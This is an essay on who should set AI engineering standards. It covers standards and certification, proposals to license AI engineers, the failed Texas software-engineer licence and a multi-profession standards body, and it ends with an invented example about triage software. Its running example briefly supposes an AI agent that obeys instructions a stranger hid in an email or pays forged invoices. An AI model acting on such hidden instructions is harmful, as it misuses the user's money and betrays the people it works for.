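# Who should set AI engineering standards: professional bodies, national standards organisations, the UN and NATO

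## What AI standards are and how they come to bind

Technical standards are published documents in which a recognised body states requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. They cover the dimensions of shipping containers, the protocol by which laptops join Wi-Fi networks, and how factories control the quality of their goods. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, began a series on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016, and Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, still described the parallel work of the main international committee as preliminary. Demand has grown since. A report from NIST (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the subjects on which people have urgently called for AI standards, including terminology, testing, risk management, security and the handling of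 training data.

Many people who want common AI safety standards disagree about who should write them. Readers need some vocabulary to follow this dispute, because everyday speech treats several different things as the same.

### What each instrument demands, and of whom

An AI agent is a system that acts for its user as well as answering questions. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, describes agents that work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. Suppose a company is about to release an agent that reads a customer's email, books travel and pays invoices. The agent might pay a forged invoice or obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email.

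A technical standard for such agents would not by itself oblige anyone, including the company's engineers, to follow it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, quotes the usual international definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and it does not require unanimity. Under the procedures of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), committees must also resolve substantial objections to reach consensus.

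A regulation is law and binds companies, though it may contain the same technical text as a standard. Under the part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* on technical barriers to trade, compliance is mandatory for technical regulations but not for standards. The agreement also covers standards adopted without consensus, which matters when companies or agencies propose to write standards by themselves.

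Checking whether the agent meets the standard is called conformity assessment, and it includes tests, inspections and audits. The company can do this itself and issue a supplier's declaration of conformity. According to Carnahan and Phelps, such declarations are usually used where a failure would do little harm, or where the authorities can punish the seller and take bad products off the market. An agent with access to a bank account is unlikely to meet the first condition, because a failure could lose the account holder's money.

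In certification, an outside body, rather than the company, judges the evidence and states in writing that the agent, or the company's way of working, meets the standard. The company must produce test reports and records, and many schemes add repeat checks. These would matter a good deal for an agent whose maker updates it every few weeks, since the certificate describes the version the certifier saw. ISO itself does not issue certificates, so no company can truthfully claim that ISO has certified it.

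An accreditation body checks that a certifier is competent and follows international rules. For AI, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. *International Standards on AI*, a list from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), says it covers the requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Accreditation is not compulsory, however, and ISO points out that a certifier without it may still be reputable. A customer who sees a certificate on the agent's web page therefore has to find out who issued it and whether anyone has checked the issuer.

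A professional licence is legal permission for a person to practise an occupation, and the authority that grants it can withdraw it for misconduct. If the law required a licence for AI engineering, the engineer who approved the agent's release would need one, and could lose it for approving carelessly, whatever the company's managers had wanted. A certificate of personal skill is weaker. It is evidence of the holder's competence, but employers may hire people without one unless a law requires it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of food-safety workers who sit an accredited examination.

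### Four kinds of standard

A call for "a standard" for AI agents leaves open what the document would contain, and the content decides what compliance can prove.

Some standards only define terms, so they cannot be used to prove anything about a product. The AI example is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), which establishes terms and concepts for use in other standards and in dealings between companies, government agencies and non-profit organisations. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, calls such vocabulary standards the foundation for the rest. This is plausible because two firms that mean different things by "autonomous" cannot follow the same rule about autonomy.

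Measurement and test-method standards specify how to evaluate a system, so that two laboratories get comparable results. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) cites ISO/IEC 24029-2, a method for evaluating how well a neural network withstands adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to fool it. A broader document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, offers guidance on testing single components and whole systems, and on checking both the data and the model. A test of the agent might show that it obeyed hidden instructions in 3 trials out of 200. Someone must then decide separately whether 3 is too many.

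Management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, set requirements for the organisation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, describes such standards as requiring organisations to establish roles, risk processes and a cycle of continuous improvement for each stage of AI development. An auditor might check whether the company has put someone in charge of the agent's risks and whether it acts on the faults it finds. A company that does these things is probably more likely to catch a dangerous fault before release, but its paperwork can be in order even if the agent pays forged invoices.

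Product performance standards state how the product itself must behave. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate this with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, leaving the maker free to choose the material. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out a better design in stainless steel. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible, to avoid impeding innovation, and the WTO code for standards bodies includes the same preference.

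Good AI examples of this last kind are harder to find. Agarwal and Nene mention IEEE 7001, which sets measurable and testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. Transparency is at least a property of the product, but a transparent agent can still be dangerous. A closer example was an IEEE project on fail-safe design, still in draft when Cihon wrote, which was to include procedures for testing and certifying that a system fails safely.

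Of the four kinds, only a product performance standard can show that the agent is safe, and it can do so only with a sound test method and only for the hazards its writers anticipated. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, and so fails to provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety. An agent standard that tested for hidden instructions but not payments would have the same defect. The defect would also be harder to notice, because a coffee pot has only a few parts that can hurt someone, while nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose agent might do.

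### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Many standards need no enforcement because firms gain by following the same ones as everyone else. Cihon calls these network standards and distinguishes them from enforced standards, which protect outsiders but go against the firm's interests. Phone makers, for example, agree on a protocol because a phone that can call only phones of the same model is worth little. AI companies have a similar interest in a common format for messages between agents. A safety standard that delays a release is more like a limit on pollution. Each firm may do better by ignoring it, whatever its competitors do, so the pressure to comply has to come from something other than self-interest.

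Standards bind most directly when a legislature or agency writes them into a rule, which turns advice into an obligation. The European Union has a gentler version, the harmonised standard. A company that meets one is legally presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. Under trade law, WTO members that choose to regulate a product must use the international standard where a suitable one exists, so an international committee can shape the law of a country that had little part in its work. Cihon notes that this duty covers only products and their related processes, which leaves out basic AI research, and that scholars disagree on whether it covers digital goods with no physical form. Countries may also depart from the international standard when urgent problems of safety or national security arise.

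Governments can get much the same result through procurement. According to Cihon, a project manager at the US Department of Defense who wants contractors to follow a standard cites it in the request for proposals and in the contract, and the department then judges the contractor's work against it. A software firm that wants the contract will comply even though no law obliges it to. If the company in the example hoped to sell its agent to the army, the cited standard could matter more to it than any statute. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) already tells clients that by engaging early with NIST's work on agents, institutions may help shape the standards before they influence procurement requirements and supervisory action.

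Private contracts can make a standard binding in the same way. A bank can refuse to buy the agent without a certificate, and a multinational can require every supplier to hold one. Pressure from customers and regulators can spread voluntary standards widely. Cihon reports that ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, even though certifying a single facility can cost more than $100,000. Cihon adds that ISO 14001 has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems, and expects AI standards to be no more than a partial solution too.

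An insurer that covers a company against claims over its AI agent may charge less if the company holds a certificate of compliance with a standard, or may refuse cover without one. Standards also matter in negligence cases, after harm has occurred. If the agent empties a customer's account and the customer sues, a court in a common-law country will ask whether the company took reasonable care, which lawyers call the standard of care. A published technical standard is convenient evidence of what careful developers do, so a company that ignored it would have to explain why. Following the standard gives the company a good argument, but usually not a complete defence.

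There is little evidence that these last two routes work for AI. Cihon covers both in one sentence, saying that standards can protect firms in lawsuits and lower their insurance premiums. The main support is a 2018 master's thesis on European cybersecurity certification, which Cihon co-wrote. The mechanism is plausible, but an insurer needs some record of losses before it can tell whether certified agents cause fewer of them, and a court needs a standard that the field takes seriously.

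### The candidates

A committee's text can acquire the force of a law, a contract or a judgment by any of these routes, so it matters who sat on the committee. Agarwal and Nene propose that governments and multilateral organisations make the laws, standards organisations write the standards and assessment procedures, researchers and industry build the testing tools, and developers and auditors handle certification. Others would give the job of writing standards and assessment procedures to someone else, or combine it with lawmaking.

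The table sets out the main candidates. Their voting rules differ considerably. For example, ISO/IEC (1994) put the threshold for publishing joint ISO and IEC standards in information technology at 75 per cent of the national bodies casting a vote, while NATO takes no votes.

| Candidate | Who belongs | Who votes | What force the result has |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed profession | Individuals who hold the required qualifications | The members, or a board that they or the state appoint | Binds licence-holders, where a statute backs the licence |
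| A joint body of several professions | Engineers, lawyers, doctors, philosophers and officials | Depends on its charter | Advice, until a law or contract adopts it |
| ISO and IEC | National standards organisations, such as BSI in the UK or ANSI in the US | The national organisations | Voluntary, until a law or contract adopts it |
| IEEE | Engineers, and organisations that pay for membership | Individuals or member organisations, depending on the project | Voluntary, until a law or contract adopts it |
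| Governments | Legislators and agency officials | Legislators, or officials acting under a statute | Law within the country's territory |
| Industry bodies | Companies in the industry | Member companies | Binds members under the terms they accepted; stronger where a public supervisor stands behind it |
| The United Nations and its agencies, such as the ITU | States; some agencies also admit companies | States | Mostly recommendations; a treaty binds the states that ratify it |
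| NATO | Allied states | Nobody; the allies decide by consensus | Under a standardization agreement (STANAG), allies undertake to apply a common standard |

Each of these bodies would give a different reason why it should write the engineering rules for AI safety. A profession can point to its members' knowledge, a legislature to its election, an international committee to the agreement of many countries, and a group of companies to the fact that its members build the systems.

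## Licensing AI engineers as a profession

The most developed plan for a licensed profession comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. She set it out briefly in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and at length in a law review article, *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Her leading example is the AI tools that developers rushed to build in 2020 to help hospitals with COVID-19, some within four weeks. Hospitals were already using some of these tools by the time two reviews came out. One tested 62 models and found none fit for clinical use. The other covered 731 systems and found five that predicted adequately.

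Sharma traces these failures to choices that engineers made, such as training on bad data, and to the decision to sell a half-finished product to desperate buyers. She argues that companies profit from speed and that legislators cannot keep up with changing techniques. People harmed by an AI system often cannot show a court what went wrong inside it. She would keep regulation and lawsuits but add a control on the engineers, because they make their decisions before there is a product to inspect.

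### How the licence would work

Sharma's plan begins with a statute that forbids building commercial AI without a licence and creates a board to grant and withdraw licences. Each state could pass such a law, but Sharma prefers a single federal board because AI products cross borders easily. The board would decide whether applicants need a particular degree, an exam or some years of work experience, and whether licence-holders must keep studying.

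Many universities already teach AI through similar courses, but very few make safety, security or ethics compulsory. Accreditation would let the profession require them. Better teaching should prevent plain technical errors, such as training a model on house prices in Seattle and using it to value property in Oaxaca. Sharma also wants engineers to recognise when a technical choice is a moral one. Her example is COMPAS, a program that US courts used in bail and sentencing. A high score meant high odds of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, but among defendants who did not reoffend, those who were black were more than twice as likely to get a higher score. Researchers showed that no design could both give scores the same meaning for every race and spread mistakes evenly. Somebody had to choose between the two, and at present that person is often an engineer with no training in such choices.

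The board and professional associations would issue practice guidelines, which would be technical standards binding on every licence-holder. Sharma points to the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry as an example to follow. Thousands of experts worked on it over six years, testing draft criteria in the field and inviting public criticism. She calls the existing AI standards from NIST and the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computer science society, "threadbare" by comparison. She argues that engineers should do this work because a regulation can require a company to red-team its model (attack it to find faults) but cannot easily specify what good red-teaming consists of, since good practice changes.

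Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the guidelines. A disciplinary tribunal would investigate and could fine the engineer, impose probation or retraining, or revoke the licence. Complainants would not have to meet the constitutional tests, such as showing a concrete injury of their own, that keep many AI cases out of US federal courts. Sharma concedes that medical boards are underfunded and tend to be lenient. She suggests funding the AI board properly, opening its proceedings and, if necessary, giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

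The last part is malpractice liability, under which a jury must respect the custom of the profession, as other members describe it in evidence. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that a whole industry is careless. An engineer who held a minority view would be safe from a malpractice claim if responsible authorities supported that view. Sharma thinks courts will apply this standard only to a licensed occupation. In return, engineers would owe a duty to outsiders whom their work harms, and they could not escape it by contract. If the guidelines required engineers to record their decisions, as doctors keep notes, an injured person would also have a better chance of finding the mistake.

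Deference to custom helps the public only where the custom is good. Suppose most developers test their agents for hidden instructions but not for forged invoices. An engineer who did the same would have a sound defence, while under ordinary negligence a jury could still find the common practice unreasonable. Sharma expects the threat of lawsuits to push the profession towards better standards. That may happen, but it could take years, and engineers would have the defence from the start.

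### Refusing an order

The licence is also meant to limit what an employer can demand. A hospital cannot make a physician see twice as many patients a day if that would mean treating them negligently. Sharma argues that Meta, similarly, could not order its engineers to publish the most capable models for anyone to download if their profession forbade it.

Without a licence, an engineer who objects to a release can complain or resign, but the manager can give the task to someone else. Under Sharma's scheme, the manager could not lawfully give it to an unlicensed person, and any licensed colleague who accepted it would run the same risk. The company would also have a financial reason to listen, because Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and an employer that forced an engineer to break the guidelines would expose itself to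 liability.

In theory, this seems to me the best part of the proposal, but it needs a guideline clear enough to settle the argument. "Do not release an agent with payment access until it has passed this test" would be clear enough, but "Test adequately" would leave the manager free to look for a licensed engineer who accepts less testing.

Sharma hopes licensing would also reduce secrecy. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new techniques from colleagues for personal gain, and the law now stops holders of patents on surgical procedures from enforcing them against other medical professionals. Sharma wants AI engineers to have the same freedom to tell people at rival firms about serious risks.

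### One signature, or every developer

*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a statutory professional, provisionally called an AI Architect, who would have to sign off certain AI systems at defined points in development and deployment, and again after substantial changes. Most programmers would need no licence. The architect would also vouch for any explanation of how the system reached its decisions, so that a bank, for instance, could not give a refused borrower a convenient but false reason.

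NiFhaolain and colleagues reviewed the 229 regulated professions that a European database lists for Ireland. In 69 of them, practitioners must carry insurance against claims for professional failure. All 69 involved risks to people's health, safety or rights, which AI systems can also harm. The proposal to license AI engineers therefore fits existing practice, but the review does not show that regulation made those occupations safer. Health, safety and rights are also categories broad enough to include letting agents and tax advisers.

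They are more explicit than Sharma about dismissal. The architect's statutory duties would rank above duties to the employer, and a company that dismissed an architect for carrying them out could face a claim for wrongful dismissal. They would also begin more gradually, by requiring an architect on every AI system that the government buys. Officials could then compare projects with and without an architect to see whether having one led to fewer human rights violations. Few proposals in this field include such a test of whether they work.

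In *To control AI, we should regulate humans* (2023), Jacob Turner, a British barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist and former solicitor, propose regulating every "individual who develops AI systems in the course of business", meaning anyone whose employer pays them to do so, including the staff of non-profit companies. Their model is British financial services, where job titles change constantly and regulators look at what a person does. They also want separate rules for companies and for the technology, as in finance, where the regulator can ban an individual or fine a firm.

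The three schemes differ on how to treat a salaried researcher who trains a model and publishes it for free. Turner and Goodman's definition covers her. NiFhaolain and colleagues would not regulate her unless she signed off the release. Sharma exempts academic research and open-source work because the people who do it are not offering a product to the public. This exemption is hard to reconcile with her own example of a profession that stops Meta from publishing its models. She also describes how the founder of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, who had no real AI engineering talent, built his product from free code and published research.

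### Doctors, lawyers and accountants

Sharma takes her title and much of her evidence from medicine. In the mid-nineteenth century, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons probed open wounds with unwashed hands. Patients sued in unprecedented numbers. In an interview with Fordham University, *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, she says that doctors lobbied to abolish licensing until the lawsuits threatened to ruin them, then lobbied for it. She expects AI engineers to change their minds about licensing for the same reason.

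Medical care did improve, but medical schools were adding laboratory science and the new study of bacteriology in the same period, so it is hard to say how much licensing contributed. Complaints are also a better check on doctors than they would be on AI engineers, because a doctor treats one patient at a time and the patient usually knows who the doctor was. The customer whose AI agent paid a forged invoice has never met its engineers, and a job applicant rejected by a biased model may not know that a model was involved. Licensing boards that wait for complaints would hear of few such cases.

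Law is the better comparison for an engineer's position inside a company. An in-house solicitor has in effect one client, the employer, but the regulator for England and Wales puts the wider public interest ahead of the client's interests when they conflict. NiFhaolain and colleagues cite this as proof that an employee can owe duties to an outside body. A solicitor can usually tell when an instruction would breach the principles of independence, honesty and integrity. It is harder for an engineer to tell whether an AI agent has been tested enough.

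Sharma also uses accounting as an example, saying that society suffered for the mistakes of the firm that audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. But Enron's auditors already belonged to a licensed profession, which suggests that a licence does not reliably stop a professional from pleasing a large client. Accountants did tighten their standards after that scandal and others, which supports her claim that professions learn.

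### What happened when states licensed software engineers

The United States has already tried to license software engineering, an occupation very similar to AI engineering. Texas had reserved the title of engineer for licence-holders since 1937, and the *Texas Engineering Practice Act* still defines an engineer as a person licensed to practise engineering in the state. By the 1990s thousands of programmers called themselves software engineers. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a discipline with its own licensing criteria. The restrictions on the title were an important reason for this first licence. John Speed of the Texas board explained in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* that they could otherwise have become an undue hardship for these programmers.

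Few engineers applied for a software licence in Texas, and in May 2002 the state board's website listed only 44 licensed engineers with software as their speciality. Most states would have required two exams, but Texas let applicants with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, skip both. The board closed the experience-only route in 2006, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018), and until 2013 candidates had to sit an exam in another branch of engineering.

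ACM had been working with the IEEE Computer Society since 1993 to make software engineering a profession, but the two societies disagreed when Texas asked them to help with its licensing exams. In May 1999 ACM's council declared licensing premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 ACM left the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too closely associated with licensing. The council feared that people would take a licence as a guarantee that its holder could produce dependable software, when nobody yet knew how to guarantee that.

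John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on licensing software engineers, set out their objections in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). Many concerned the American licence as it then stood. Candidates had to pass a general exam that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and engineers needed a separate licence for each state. Nearly all states exempted people who worked for a company, so the law would have excluded almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software. A new federal licence with its own exam, and no exemption for employees, would avoid these problems.

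Other objections to licensing would apply just as strongly to AI engineers. Knight and Leveson found no agreed and complete body of knowledge on which to examine candidates. An exam took about three years to revise, too slow for a field that changes rapidly and constantly, and legal challenges from candidates had forced examiners to use only multiple-choice questions. Because employers badly needed programmers, the exam could require only minimal competence, which would do little for safety. Knight and Leveson's view of malpractice also differs from Sharma's later one. They expected juries and insurers, rather than engineers, to gradually decide what counted as good practice. Sharma's customary standard partly addresses this by tying juries to expert opinion, but it does not bind insurers.

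The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the American engineering licensing exams, agreed to develop one for software engineering after ten of its member boards wrote in support, as C+S Engineer reported in *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The first candidates took it in 2013. According to NCEES, only 81 people took it in five sittings, and 19 registered for April 2018. In one year of NCEES results, 16 first-time candidates took the software exam, compared with 1,608 for electrical power. NCEES held the last software exam in April 2019.

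IEEE-USA, the American branch of the engineers' association, blamed the low numbers partly on the general exam, for which many competent software engineers had not studied. Programmers at software companies also had little reason to take the exam, because they did not need the licence. David Parnas, a software engineer who has long campaigned for licensing, argued in *Software Engineering* (2021) that efforts to turn software into an engineering discipline will fail until legislation requires the makers of certain kinds of software to hold a licence.

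The 81 candidates are strong evidence against a voluntary licence, but I would not treat them as evidence against the compulsory one Sharma proposes. Reserving a title is not enough. Every Canadian province and territory restricts the title of software engineer, but NiFhaolain and colleagues report that regulators there have had trouble controlling the work because it overlaps with ordinary software development.

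Licensing was most common where the state checked the work. Knight and Leveson put the share of licensed engineers in 2001 at about 40 per cent in civil engineering and 10 per cent in electrical engineering. Anyone who designs a road or a public building must submit the design to a state agency. The person who authorises the submission must hold a licence, but others who work on the design need not. AI products mostly reach the public without such a check. NiFhaolain and colleagues would introduce one through government purchasing, which makes their proposal the closer match to civil engineering.

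### Knowledge, boundaries and entry

People still object, as they did in 1999, that the field has no settled knowledge. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has considered treating software developers as professionals, doubts that AI engineers are ready for a professional standard of care. Sharma replies that people are building models without knowing the basic statistics needed to do it properly, and that a profession can forbid the worst practices long before it agrees on the best. She adds that medicine has never had complete standards. Her argument is convincing for errors like those in the COVID tools, but less so for the most advanced models, whose dangerous faults may be ones that no licensed engineer knows how to find.

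It is also unclear which work counts as AI engineering. Training a model surely does, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the result does too. She would let the board decide and revise its answer over time, as has happened in medicine, where nurse practitioners now do work once reserved for physicians. Knight and Leveson raised the same problem for software, asking whether someone who uses a spreadsheet is practising software engineering. The question matters more under a compulsory licence, because anyone who does the covered work without one is breaking the law. Licensing only the person who signs removes most of the difficulty. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) considers professional status for a related group, the people who check AI systems.

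A licensing board may exclude too many people. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that doctors have used their boards to keep physicians scarce. She would give the AI board as many non-practising as practising members and otherwise rely on antitrust law. In the interview published by Fordham University, she suggests filling half the seats with people from related or affected disciplines. That should help, though it somewhat weakens her claim that engineers know best how to write the rules.

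Sharma responds to the worry that licensing would slow innovation by arguing that research would remain unrestricted and fewer bad products would reach the market. Turner and Goodman think that a regulated workforce would help Britain compete on quality, as its lawyers and accountants do. Neither reply covers small companies that cannot afford a licensed engineer, though Sharma argues that a portable licence would help engineers leave large firms and raise money for their own.

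### Large teams, foreign engineers and machine-written code

Hundreds of people may work on one AI system, and each can plausibly blame the others. Sharma proposes a rule drawn from the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The lead engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. He argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The disciplinary committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held instead that the engineer whose seal approves the design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the red-teaming.

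The rule gives somebody a reason to check. But no one person can verify everything that went into a large model, the way an engineer can recalculate the load on a steel rod. A company might also use the rule to shift blame onto one employee. NiFhaolain and colleagues say that personal responsibility must not absolve the corporation, and Turner and Goodman's separate rules for firms would also guard against this.

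A simpler problem is that an American board cannot discipline an engineer in Bangalore or Shenzhen who holds no American licence, and a company that disliked the rules could move its training work abroad. In the European Union, some professional regulators must warn their counterparts in other member states when they restrict or ban a practitioner, but no such arrangement exists worldwide. A country could instead require a licensed engineer to sign off every system sold there, wherever the system was built. That engineer would need access to the foreign team's records, and the rule would not cover systems the company never sold in that country.

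The newest difficulty for licensing is that engineers now write much less of the code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. Anthropic produced both figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

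Sharma's case assumes that engineers choose the data and configure the model, and that they would be more careful if they could lose their livelihood. An AI system doing the same work has no livelihood to lose. The nearest reply in her article is that malpractice law already divides responsibility within medical and legal teams that include unlicensed people, so a supervising engineer could answer for an AI system as a surgeon answers for an assistant. But a surgeon can watch the assistant work, whereas an engineer who approves thousands of lines of machine-written code a day cannot read them all carefully, and may well ask another AI system to check them. Guidelines would have to specify what the engineer must personally examine before signing, such as the system's permission to spend money and the results of its safety tests.

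## A joint body of engineers, lawyers, doctors, philosophers and officials

If AI engineers had to sign off their systems, somebody would have to write the guidelines, and parts of them would cover questions outside engineering. Engineers can measure how often an AI agent that pays invoices follows hidden instructions, but how many failures are too many depends on how much the agent can spend, who bears the loss and whether they can recover it. An engineer has no more authority on these questions than the customer whose money is at stake.

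The case for having several professions draft AI safety standards together is that a safety requirement mixes facts about a system with judgments about how much harm is acceptable, who has a duty to prevent it and what an injured person should receive. In *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of AI*, Johnson and Bowman (2021) make a similar argument for multi-stakeholder bodies, in which several kinds of affected party take part in decisions. They think such bodies could combine private expertise with public interests and change their rules faster than governments can amend a treaty.

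Johnson and Bowman take one of their precedents from medicine. In 1990 the drug regulators of Japan, the United States and Europe joined with industry associations to harmonise their technical requirements for medicines. Johnson and Bowman credit the resulting council with getting drugs to patients sooner without strengthening or weakening national standards. The council is a good precedent for regulators and companies working together, but a weaker one for including lawyers and philosophers, because its founders all came from regulators and industry. The regulators could also put their agreements into effect, which a body of professionals could not do by itself.

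### What each profession would bring

Engineers know what a laboratory can measure. A committee without them might require a system to "be fair" without specifying anything that can be tested. It might also require the impossible, such as the two kinds of racial fairness that the sentencing program COMPAS could not satisfy at the same time.

Doctors know the conditions in which a medical system is used. Software that does well on tidy stored records may do badly in a crowded emergency department, where a nurse has had time to enter only half the data. For an agent that pays invoices, accountants would be more useful than doctors, so some of the body's members should change with the subject.

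Lawyers turn a general "should" into a duty that a named person or company owes to somebody. They also decide which records an injured person would need to prove a claim. If no lawyer takes part, the standard may make everyone responsible for safety, which lets each party blame the others.

The philosopher's contribution is the least obvious. Philosophers are trained to notice when two people who seem to disagree about facts really disagree about values, and to make the case for an option that nobody in the room likes, though they have no special access to the right answer. A committee without a philosopher still makes moral choices, but it may not notice that it is making them, for instance when it adopts a measure of accuracy that counts a missed heart attack and a needless examination as equal errors.

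Officials know what a ministry can inspect and afford, and they can put the standard into a law or a purchasing contract. Without them, the other members may write a good standard that nobody adopts.

This argument is plausible, but it relies on examples. It would be stronger if someone had compared standards written with and without these professions.

### How the body would work

Medicine already has a procedure for getting mixed groups of experts to agree on a text. CONSORT is a checklist of what researchers should report about a randomised trial. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) extended it to trials of medical AI. A joint body could borrow most of the steps used to develop that extension.

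The first step is to choose members. Liu and colleagues had a steering group of 15, invited 169 experts to vote, let those experts suggest others and admitted people who had written in after a public announcement. The stakeholders included doctors, statisticians, computer scientists, company representatives, journal editors, regulators, patients, funders, and experts in law and ethics. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, a tutorial on preparing medical guidelines, says that organisers should decide before any vote how they will select the panel and handle conflicts of interest. A joint AI body would also have to fix the number of seats for each profession, because on a panel of 80 engineers and 5 lawyers, the engineers would largely determine the result.

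The staff would next separate technical questions from questions of value. Engineers and doctors can test how often the software misses an urgent patient. Every member should vote on how many misses a hospital may accept, because testing cannot settle that. Some questions will be of both kinds. To define an urgent patient, for example, doctors need medical knowledge and a view about how long a person in pain may reasonably wait.

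Drafting comes next. Liu and colleagues searched the American trial registry and found 316 AI trials, of which only 7 had published results. They drew up 29 candidate items for the checklist from these, an earlier review and consultations with experts. It is also worth checking that nobody else is already writing the same standard. *Guidance for reporting artificial intelligence technology evaluations for ultrasound scanning* describes such a check, made in a database of medical guidelines before work started.

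The members then vote by the Delphi method. They rate each proposal anonymously in a questionnaire, usually see how the group rated it, and rate it again. Anonymity lets a junior nurse contradict a famous professor and a company's employee vote against the company's interest. In the CONSORT-AI survey, participants scored each item from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant critical, and proposed 12 new items. The first round received 103 responses and the second 91.

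In January 2020, 31 of them met for two days in Birmingham to discuss all 41 items. After each discussion they voted anonymously by keypad, and an item needed 80 per cent of the vote to be included. The steering group had set this threshold in advance, and it did not apply to the surveys. If all 31 voted, 7 people could keep an item out. The final checklist has 14 new items.

A Delphi vote measures agreement, and experts can agree on something false. Delphi votes are also secret, whereas Johnson and Bowman want multi-stakeholder bodies to be open about who votes and which discussions lead to decisions, since outsiders have little other reason to trust them. A joint body could publish its members' names and the vote totals for each profession while keeping individual votes secret. Readers could then see whether a clause passed with only the engineers' support.

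Public comment would have to go further than it did for CONSORT-AI, because a safety standard affects many people who never read medical journals. Liu and colleagues tested the nearly finished checklist on 34 people, some of them outsiders, and then changed only the wording. The body should publish a full draft, answer the main objections in writing and vote again on any clause whose meaning changes.

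The published standard would record the vote on each clause and the losing side's reasons. It would also need a revision date. CONSORT was updated twice in its first two decades or so, and an AI standard would need updating far more often. A serious accident or a new kind of model should be enough to reopen a clause before the scheduled revision.

### An illustration: sorting patients by urgency

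Suppose a health ministry asks the joint body for a standard on software that sorts patients as they arrive at an emergency department. The software reads the nurse's notes and the patient's age, pulse and blood pressure, then puts each patient in an urgent or ordinary queue. The clauses and numbers in this example are invented.

| Subject | Who drafts it | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "urgent" | Doctors and nurses | A patient is urgent if two emergency physicians who later read the full record agree that treatment should have begun within ten minutes |
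| Testing | Engineers | The supplier tests the software on 20,000 past patients of the hospital that will use it, none of them in the training data, and repeats the test after every update |
| Overruling the software | Doctors and nurses | A nurse may move a patient to the urgent queue at any time without giving a reason |
| Records and responsibility | Lawyers | The hospital keeps each score for ten years, with the version of the software that produced it, and gives it to the patient on request; the hospital answers to the patient for a wrong score and may recover its costs from the supplier |
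| Reasons | Philosophers | The hospital publishes its limit on missed urgent patients, the reason for it and the best argument against it |
| Inspection | Officials | The hospital reports any death that follows a missed urgent case to the regulator within seven days; the regulator may order the hospital to stop using the software |
| Limit on missed urgent patients | Everyone | In dispute |

The dispute is about age. Each year the hospital sees 1,000 urgent patients under 75 and 500 who are older, and it has enough staff to put only a fixed number of patients in the urgent queue. Serious illness is harder to spot in older people, who are more likely to have a heart attack without chest pain. If the software simply picks the patients most likely to be urgent, it misses 40 of the younger group (4 per cent) and 50 of the older group (10 per cent), 90 in all.

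The doctors want the standard to require this setting because it misses the fewest patients. The lawyers object that software which misses older patients at two and a half times the rate of younger ones risks a discrimination claim, and they propose equal rates. The engineers run the test again. With the same staff, equal rates mean missing 7 per cent of each group, or 70 younger and 35 older patients, which raises the total to 105. Equal rates also require a separate cut-off score for each age group, and the lawyers would have to defend that difference in treatment.

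Everyone now agrees on the facts. The philosopher points out that the doctors count every missed patient equally and want the fewest misses overall, whereas the lawyers think each urgent patient is entitled to the same chance of being noticed. She suggests a compromise that caps the share of urgent patients missed in any group at 8 per cent. The engineers find that 40 older and about 57 younger patients would be missed under this cap, 97 in all. The official remarks that one more doctor on each shift would allow a longer urgent queue and fewer misses in both groups. The ministry can pay for the extra doctor, but this is outside the scope of a standard.

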